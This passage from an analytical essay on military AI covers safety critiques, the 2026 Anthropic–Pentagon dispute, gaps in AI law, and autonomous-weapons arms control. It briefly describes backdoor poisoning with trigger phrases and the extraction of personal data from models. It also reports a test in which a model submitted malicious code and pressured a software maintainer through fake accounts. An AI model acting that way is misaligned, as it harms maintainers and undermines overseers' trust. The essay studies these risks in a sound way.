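Khlaaf and Myers West fear that such terms will mislead the people who manage risk in the armed forces. Suppose a company announces a safety case for a general model, and a contractor builds the model into software that translates intercepted phone calls. The official approving the software recognises the term and assumes that somebody has checked the system for this use. Nobody has lied, but the army now relies on a translator untested on frightened people speaking a local dialect over a bad line.

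Critics cite press reports that Israel's military used foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models were less accurate in Arabic. A mistranslation could feed into other targeting software. In a hypothetical sequence of three steps, each right 90 percent of the time and with independent errors, all three would be right only about 73 percent of the time. Another Israeli tool reportedly estimated how many civilians were in an area by counting mobile phones, which missed people whose phones were switched off and children who didn't own one.

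These examples show that armies field tools with serious flaws, but not that a company's safety claims led anyone to approve those tools. The mechanism Khlaaf and Myers West describe is plausible, but they don't document a case of it or name an official who was misled by such claims.

### Task Force Lima

Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to create a framework for evaluating foundation models in defence. In November 2023 the trade publication DefenseScoop reported that the task force was exploring more than 180 uses for generative AI. These uses need very different thresholds for failure, because a tool that summarises contracts can fail fairly often without hurting anyone, while one that proposes targets can't.

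According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force instead evaluated the models' general capabilities. Its work ended with the creation of the Artificial Intelligence Rapid Capabilities Cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Experiments with users are useful for learning whether people like a tool but poor for finding rare failures. If 50 officers each try a system 20 times, and it fails once in every 1,000 uses, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will see it fail.

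There is little evidence about what the cell did. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that few details of its testing methods were public, which is a fair objection to secrecy but doesn't prove that the tests were bad. They also write that proper safety procedures would have easily exposed the risks, but they didn't carry out those procedures on any of the pilots.

These critics have some support from inside the armed forces. In 2023 Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases". Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 also bears out their prediction that the Pentagon would lower its standards for speed. But he did so openly, by allowing officials to waive requirements, without using the language of safety engineering to make the change look careful.

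### From personal data to target lists

Six months before that paper, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers were focusing on the wrong military risks. Governments worried that AI would help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but paid much less attention to its existing use in surveillance and targeting.

Anti-militarist critics object to the reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Almost no model had reached that level by 2024, so the armed forces could adapt existing models for the battlefield without triggering the rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the objection applies to any rule based on computing power, because a small model built for one military task may do that task better than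 a large general one.

Khlaaf and colleagues are most concerned about personal data. Companies train commercial models on material they scrape from the internet or buy from data brokers, including details of people's lives. A model can retain some of these details, and attackers can extract them just by asking it the right questions. An enemy could then use them to track people or choose targets. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" a person's data, but Khlaaf and colleagues cite work in which the update itself helped attackers reconstruct the removed data.

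Khlaaf and colleagues also give examples of companies offering commercial AI for targeting. Microsoft suggested to the Pentagon that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help its computers find targets, and the contractor Primer Technologies advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources. None of the examples shows an army extracting someone's data from a commercial model and then attacking that person. Lavender and Israel's other tools did use personal data, but Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that these tools aren't foundation models. An intelligence agency would often find it easier to buy personal data from a broker than to extract it from a model.

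Another of their examples points to a more likely danger. Someone connected a pair of smart glasses to a facial recognition service, which found web pages about strangers in the street, and then used a language model to infer their names and jobs. Removing personal data from the model's training would not have protected these people, because the facial recognition service supplied the facts.

Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models give enemies new ways into military systems. An attacker could plant false material on web pages that developers are likely to scrape, or influence the workers who rate a model's answers during training. The model might then behave normally until a particular phrase set it off. Engineers usually guard against sabotage by recording where every part of a system came from, a practice called traceability, but nobody can do this fully for a model trained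 on a large share of the internet. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armies may have to keep their systems separate from commercial models, though they acknowledge that purpose-built military models would still make mistakes.

This part of *Mind the Gap* still applies. A more capable model is just as hard to trace, and an army is likely to trust it with more tasks.

### What later events changed

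Britain's AI Security Institute can reply that it looks for threats to the public and has never claimed to certify weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West are therefore unfair to compare its approach with Task Force Lima's. The criticism applies much more directly to the task force, whose job was to decide how the Pentagon should evaluate models for its own use. An army could still mistake an institute's test for an endorsement, as Khlaaf warned when Britain renamed its institute, but the army would be partly to blame.

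A bigger problem for Khlaaf and Myers West is that testers have since observed some of the behaviour the two had called speculative. They had criticised AI companies for preparing safety cases about models that might try to undermine safety measures, a possibility they considered too vague and hypothetical for serious engineering. But in July 2026, during a test by the British institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. An engineer writing a safety case for a military AI agent now has to account for the possibility that the software will act against people's wishes, which makes alignment research part of the safety engineering that Khlaaf and Myers West want to protect from it.

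Their technical claims are also out of date. They wrote that neural networks, the technology behind these models, "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning tasks unlike those in their training data. Models have since solved research problems that no human had solved, so this no longer holds as a general rule. It is still a reasonable worry in war, where an opponent tries to create situations unlike any in the training data. Greater ability also does not establish how often a model fails. A model that does brilliant work 99 times in 100 still fails 100 times as often as the strictest integrity level allows, which is one failure in 10,000.

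They also refuse to compare AI with human performance, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This makes sense for a reactor's shutdown system, which no human could replace, but it is less convincing for targeting, where the alternative may be an exhausted officer. A fair comparison, though, has to count the extra attacks that an AI tool makes possible, which defenders of AI targeting seldom do. Suppose, as an invented example, that officers wrongly identify 5 percent of their targets and a tool only 2 percent. If the officers can find 100 targets a month and the tool finds 1,000, the officers make 5 mistakes a month and the tool makes 20.

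Nobody can show that a system is safe enough for a job without naming the job and saying how much risk is acceptable. The central argument therefore applies to the models of early 2025 and to their successors, however good they are.

### More dependable weapons

An anti-militarist objects instead that Khlaaf and Myers West might succeed. If engineers wrote honest safety cases for targeting software and fixed the faults they found, armies would get weapons that worked better. The weapons' legitimacy would also be deserved, making them harder to oppose than weapons with only a "veneer of safety".

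Suppose better engineering cuts a tool's error rate from one in ten to one in a thousand. If the army carries out the same number of strikes, far fewer civilians die by mistake. The number of mistaken deaths would rise only if the army carried out more than a hundred times as many strikes. So the objection has to rest mainly on something other than the number of mistaken deaths, either the belief that killing the intended targets is also wrong or the belief that governments with reliable weapons will enter wars they would otherwise avoid. WILPF holds both beliefs.

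WILPF also rejects how Khlaaf and Myers West frame their case, because it sees a policy that keeps American forces ahead of their rivals as part of the problem. The two writers warn that careless adoption could put the United States at a disadvantage against China, and they credit Cold War risk standards with helping build American "technological advantage and defense prowess". Starr, the hero of their history, helped develop the atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima and believed that Truman was right to use such weapons against Japan.

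Khlaaf and Myers West have a good practical reason to warn about compromised weapons and dead American soldiers, because officials who would ignore an argument for peace may listen to this one. They also invoke danger to defend ordinary procedures, whereas securitization usually invokes it to justify exceptional measures.

In the short run, the two groups could support the same strict testing requirement. Khlaaf and Myers West believe that established engineering principles would rule out many AI systems for military use, and if Schwarz is right that armies update their software faster than anyone can test it, the requirement would exclude many more. The groups would disagree once a system passed, because AI Now's argument gives no reason to keep a reliable targeting tool out of service if its use is lawful, while WILPF would still want to ban it.

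### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is a useful test of whether safety claims make military AI look acceptable, because the company presents itself as especially careful and had gone further into secret military work than its rivals. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). By February 2026, Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Tech Brew's *The Pentagon challenges AI ethics*.

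Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The contracts allowed much other military work, including target recommendations that a human approves. Claude was part of the Maven system that US forces used in the war with Iran.

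Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on 15 February that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic and three other leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* traces the dispute to the use of Claude in the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The capture can't fully explain the dispute, because Axios described months of difficult negotiations, and Hegseth also ordered in January that "any lawful use" language be added to AI contracts.

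On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Amodei refused on 26 February, giving a different reason for each limit. DW reported that he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and said AI was not yet reliable enough to power deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control. The first objection is one of principle, but the second could stop applying if AI became more reliable. According to The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026), he accepted that the technology might someday be useful in fully autonomous weapons.

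Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, quotes Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, as saying that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to develop autonomous weapons. If so, Anthropic's limits on these uses would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was about who had the right to set them. If the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", only the law would restrain how the Pentagon used the AI, and no treaty bans autonomous weapons.

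On 3 March, three days after the first strikes on Iran, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was "a significant supply chain risk". Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, calls this an unprecedented move against an American company. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from the department's systems "as soon as practical", but allowed up to 180 days. Allowing that long seems inconsistent with treating the products as dangerous, though it may reflect how much the armed forces had come to depend on them.

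Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The appeals court ruled on the government's power to exclude a supplier, not on whether Claude was reliable enough for weapons.

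*Mind the Gap* warned in 2024 that commercial models could be a weak point in military supply chains. The Pentagon later reached the same conclusion about one such model, a few days after the model's maker refused the Pentagon's terms.

The dispute gives some support to the claim that safety work makes military AI look acceptable. Anthropic could point to two things it would not do, and people who heard about those refusals might assume that the rest of its military work was acceptable. Its reputation for caution may also have helped it get Claude into classified systems, although there is no public evidence that officials chose Claude for that reason.

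The Pentagon then punished Anthropic for its safety commitments, which is harder to reconcile with the claim. If it had valued them as a way of making military AI look responsible, it would have had good reason to keep them, especially as it said it didn't want to do what they prohibited. The government also demanded fewer restrictions while the company resisted, the reverse of the roles in *Safety Co-Option*, where AI companies use the race to press weak standards on the state. Anthropic resisted partly because its product wasn't reliable enough, which is close to Khlaaf and Myers West's own argument.

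That doesn't make Anthropic's limits adequate by the critics' standards. Rosen considers the dispute a failure of governance because it left questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons to a contract negotiation. Khlaaf and Myers West had already cited Anthropic's 2024 partnership with Palantir among the efforts to bring foundation models into defence on the basis of general capability tests. Amodei never said publicly how reliable a model would have to be, so his refusal didn't supply the missing threshold.

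A ban on fully autonomous weapons can also leave ICRAC's conditions for human control unmet. It doesn't cover an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds, because that officer is formally in charge. The limit on surveillance protected only Americans, so it would not have stopped an army from using Claude to sift the phone records of everyone in a foreign city.

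## What the critics want instead

Governments have written a good deal of AI law in recent years, but most of it does not cover defence or intelligence work. This gap is part of the reason Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over a contract, and the critics disagree about what should fill it.

### Where AI law stops

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed of these laws. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a private company does the work. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must still follow the Act, but an army that takes a civilian product and uses it only for war does not. For example, the Act limits how police can use software that recognises faces in camera footage, but it doesn't apply when an army uses the same software to choose whom to bomb.

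The legislators explained in the preamble that national security is a matter for member states and that international law is the better framework for military AI. The second reason is weaker because states have not agreed on a treaty about AI in war.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) unconditionally excludes "matters relating to national defence". Article 3(2) also lets governments exempt work that protects their national security interests, but only if that work respects international law and democratic institutions.

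The main AI summits also kept mostly to civilian AI. At Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, governments discussed misuse and loss of control, but not their own armies' use of AI. France held separate military talks alongside the Paris summit in 2025, where around two dozen countries signed a non-binding declaration on human control of AI weapons. None of the seven themes India chose for its February 2026 summit was military. Governments have instead discussed military AI at a separate series of meetings. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) lists three, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026.

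Leaving military AI off the agenda probably made it easier to get both American and Chinese officials to attend the Bletchley summit. But companies now sell the same models to civilian and military customers, so neither the civilian nor the military meetings cover all the ways the models are used.

### Prohibit, regulate, test or refuse

WILPF asks for the most. Acheson wants a global prohibition on military AI, a pledge from banks and pension funds not to invest in it, and a pledge from technology companies, engineers and academics never to help develop it. Acheson also wants governments to reduce the number of data centres and the overall use of AI. The recommendations include no system of inspection. Divestment would be the easiest part to check, because many pension funds publish what they own, but hard to carry out. A fund that avoided every company selling AI to armies would have to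 give up Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which are in most ordinary stock-market funds.

Stop Killer Robots and ICRAC want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit those that target people and require meaningful human control over the rest. The treaty's scope would depend on how it defines an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group in Geneva, covers only weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, which leaves out tools like Lavender.

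ICRAC tries to cover such tools with a separate demand that armies not use AI in targeting where its use "is shown to be contrary to international law". The word "shown" weakens this demand, because somebody has to produce the evidence and armies keep most of it secret. A tool could stay in service for years while outsiders tried to prove that it was unlawful.

The AI Now Institute would put the burden of proof on the army, which could not use a system until independent assessors had accepted the evidence for that use. This is a better rule for a secretive institution, since a lack of evidence would keep the system out of use. But suitable assessors would be hard to find. They would need security clearance, knowledge of both weapons and AI, and no ties to industry, and most people who meet the first two requirements work for armies or their suppliers.

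Other proposals address scientists. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, borrow a term from the scholar Michael Rothberg for people who contribute to an injustice, or benefit from it, without directing it. They think many AI researchers are in this position. They want researchers to refuse military money and collaboration where they can, join unions and campaigns, and protest.

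Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia extend this to "basic" research, which has no stated military purpose. They cite a study of Pentagon grant calls from 2007 to 2023, in which officials often favoured proposals that suited military objectives and sometimes asked universities to train students "for the defense workforce". They argue that researchers who can't avoid the money should look for ways to "sabotage" the military's agenda through collective action. They acknowledge that a tenured professor can refuse a grant much more safely than a student from abroad.

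Refusal can start at once, without a treaty, but its record is mixed. Google's workers pushed the company out of Project Maven in 2018, but the Pentagon found other suppliers and was still using Maven in the war with Iran. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also credit a workers' campaign with helping to get Microsoft to reduce its ties with the Israeli military. In both cases the workers changed what their employer did, but an army can carry on if it has other suppliers.

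Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want scientists to get more involved in arms control. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and they accept nuclear deterrence, so they aren't anti-militarists. They worry about simulations in which language models playing national leaders tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare runs used nuclear weapons. Nobody can yet inspect a model and establish that it won't do this in a crisis.

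Fujimoto and Benz therefore propose research into inspection methods. Rival countries would agree on which parts of a military system inspectors could examine, such as its code, training data or logs. They would also monitor the computing power that armed forces use for AI, but not what civilian companies use. Monitoring computing power depends on a guess that military systems that use more of it are more dangerous, which Fujimoto and Benz say researchers still need to test. Khlaaf and colleagues' objection to computing thresholds applies here too, since software that scores people from their phone records probably wouldn't need an unusual amount of computing power.

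In an essay for the Kroc Institute, Peter Quaranto supports a treaty on autonomous weapons. He suggests that without one, countries could still adopt voluntary safeguards alone or in pairs, for instance to keep AI from distorting leaders' decisions in a crisis or to stop criminals and terrorists from getting it. He also wants more money for AI that helps prevent or end wars.

| Remedy | What it would forbid | Who must act | How others could check |
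|---|---|---|---|
| Total prohibition | All military use of AI | All states | No system proposed |
| Divestment and pledges | Investing in military AI or working on it | Funds, companies, workers | Published holdings, whistleblowers |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Those that target people or escape human control | States that join | Still to be negotiated |
| Ban on unlawful AI targeting | AI targeting shown to break international law | Armed forces | Courts, investigators, journalists |
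| Independent safety assessment | Any use that fails its assessment | Governments and assessors | Evidence for each use |
| Refusal by researchers | Military funding and collaboration | Scientists and universities | Disclosure of grants |
| Arms-control research | Nothing yet | Scientists and diplomats | Monitoring of military computing |
| Voluntary safeguards | Whatever each government accepts | One or two governments | Little beyond trust |

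### Where the remedies conflict

The critics' proposals would treat three military systems differently: an attack drone that finds and strikes vehicles after launch, a program that lists suspected militants for an officer to approve, and a program that orders spare parts. WILPF would forbid all three. A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover only the drone, and might allow it with restrictions because it attacks vehicles rather than people. ICRAC would also bar the program that lists militants if someone showed that using it was unlawful. Under AI Now's approach, each system could go into service once it passed its assessment.

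An assessment regime can therefore allow weapons that a prohibition would ban, and it could also make a later prohibition harder to win. If the drone passes, its maker has an official finding in its favour, the army trains crews to use it, and a government that wanted to ban it would have to scrap a weapon its own assessors had approved. A supporter of assessment can reply that without an assessment, the army would buy the drone anyway and nobody outside the army would know how often it hit the wrong vehicle. Both arguments are probably right. WILPF's total ban would leave no weapons to assess, but a treaty could reduce the conflict between the two approaches by banning some weapons outright and requiring assessments for the rest, which is close to what Stop Killer Robots means by "prohibit and regulate".

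Refusal also conflicts with arms control. Inspectors need help from people who understand the weapons, and scientists who decline all military collaboration leave that work to colleagues with fewer objections. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia could answer that civilian agencies should pay for research on inspection. That would work for developing methods of reading a model's logs, but somebody would still have to test them on military systems.

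Quaranto and WILPF disagree more simply. He wants to expand the use of AI for peacebuilding, while Acheson wants less AI in general.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Only one of these remedies, a treaty on autonomous weapons, has come before governments as a formal proposal for negotiation. In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a review conference, held about every five years, and had to decide whether to start negotiating the treaty.

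In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. By halfway through the conference, the campaign had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

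But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), it had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons and blocked the conference's agenda on the opening day.

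*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how the text was weakened, though it isn't neutral, because Løvold supports a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which usually means the wording isn't agreed. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still promised to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

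Under the final decision, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drawing up an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided and the Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

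For the previous few years the group's task had been to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and it must now write the instrument itself. That is progress, though not much after twelve years of talks, and either Washington or Moscow can still stop the result from becoming law. The United States would accept an agreement as long as it had no legal force. Russia resisted even the word used for negotiating one, so a compromise that satisfied Washington might still fail.

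The decision covers only autonomous weapons. Even a binding protocol based on the draft definition would not cover target lists that a human approves, or limit the planning software and surveillance that WILPF also wants to prohibit.

### The case against AI arms control

Some opponents think any such agreement would be worse than none. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that nobody could verify a treaty on AI. They say inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief and, within hours, help with a cyberattack, with "no inspectable change in inventory".

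They also expect China to cheat, because American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own people ignored it. Dodge and Hochberg compare this with Germany, which rearmed in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and with the Soviet Union's poor record on arms agreements. They argue that because China is behind in advanced models and chips, a treaty that slowed both countries would mostly take away the United States' lead. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people for as long as possible.

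According to a note in the paper, Claude largely wrote the section containing most of the verification argument after a conversation with one of its two authors, and both edited it. That is an odd origin for a section that warns of AI developing "a mind of their own", but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The paper is about general limits on advanced AI, which most of the critics don't propose. A ban on drones that hunt people would leave American companies free to build better language models, so the United States would give up much less of its lead. But the ban would be at least as hard to verify as general limits. The difference between a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that doesn't may be a few lines of code, which a software update could change the day after an inspection. A large data centre is easier to detect than such a change, because it needs a great deal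 of electricity and thousands of specialised chips.

Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy depends on tracking those chips. They say computing power cannot be inspected or capped, but also that the United States should control who gets it. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. These cases show that evasion is common, which is a problem for both export controls and treaties. Dodge and Hochberg reply that stricter policing would help, but it could also help treaty inspectors.

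Paul Scharre's objection is narrower and harder to answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), he and Megan Lamberth argued that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, because AI is a general technology with too many uses. Limits on specific weapons might work, depending on how useful armies find the weapon compared with how horrible people think it is, and on practical matters such as whether the rule is clear and whether others can see a violation. WILPF's ban does badly by these tests. A ban on machines deciding to launch nuclear weapons does better, since most people find the idea appalling and only nine states would have to agree. A ban on autonomous drones falls in between, and Ukraine and Russia keep making the drones more useful.

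### How good inspectors have to be

Imperfect verification can still be worth having. In the version of the earlier two-state example where both states raced however much they trusted each other, each state got 4 if both held back, 5 if it raced alone and 2 if both raced. Suppose these states sign a treaty, and one considers racing in secret. It gets 5 if nobody notices, but if inspectors catch it, its rival starts racing too and both get 2.

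If *q* is the chance of getting caught, cheating is worth 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* on average, or 5 − 3*q*, which is less than 4 when *q* is above one third. Inspectors who found only half of all secret programmes would therefore give both states a reason to comply. But someone who expects superintelligence to bring decisive advantage might value winning alone at 12, and inspectors would then have to catch more than 80 percent of cheats. Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism is therefore more justified for a treaty on superintelligence than for one on drones, provided that inspectors can find the drones' software.

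The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on a violation. If the rival does nothing, cheating is worth 5 however often inspectors detect it. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to respond, so the treaty failed because of weak enforcement, and better inspection would not have saved it.

### What past treaties show

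Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, which was legal and looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that experts built a detector that could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without opening the missile. This let inspectors check compliance without relying on trust or exposing secrets. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. Cheating was still possible, but the United States detected what it said was the deployment of a banned Russian missile. It withdrew in 2019, and the treaty collapsed.

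The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent, but it is closer to the case of AI. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Fujimoto and Benz blame the failure to agree on inspections partly on the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills and the civilian uses of the same work. All of these apply to AI. They think software will be even harder to verify.

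Shaw and colleagues accept that AI fits poorly with treaties that define and count weapons, so they propose "anticipatory arms control", which means agreeing on restraint before armies come to depend on a technology. In April 2026 they and others brought more than 100 people from AI companies, governments and universities to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers published seven principles, including meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a duty on AI developers to help govern risks. They plan another meeting for April 2027.

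This partly avoids the verification problem, because companies can decide not to release a dangerous model without waiting for a treaty. AI could also help inspectors, for instance by spotting changes at a weapons site in satellite images. But the principles are voluntary, and they would restrain China only if Chinese companies and officials adopted them. They also cover only nuclear and biological risks. Anticipatory arms control has probably come too late for autonomous drones.

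States did once act in time under the same convention that disappointed campaigners in Geneva. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But they gave up little, because their armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers did.

Campaigners prefer the landmine treaty as a precedent. After members of the same convention agreed only on weak rules in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and their complete ban opened for signature in December 1997. More than 160 countries eventually joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. The ban still made mines disreputable, and production and trade fell sharply, even among some states that never signed. Løvold expects supporters of rules on AI weapons to look outside the convention too.

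Campaigners against autonomous weapons would start at a disadvantage. By the 1990s armies could do without most of their mines, whereas many now regard autonomous drones as the future of war. The landmine ban itself has also lost support among countries that fear attack. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia, decided to leave it.
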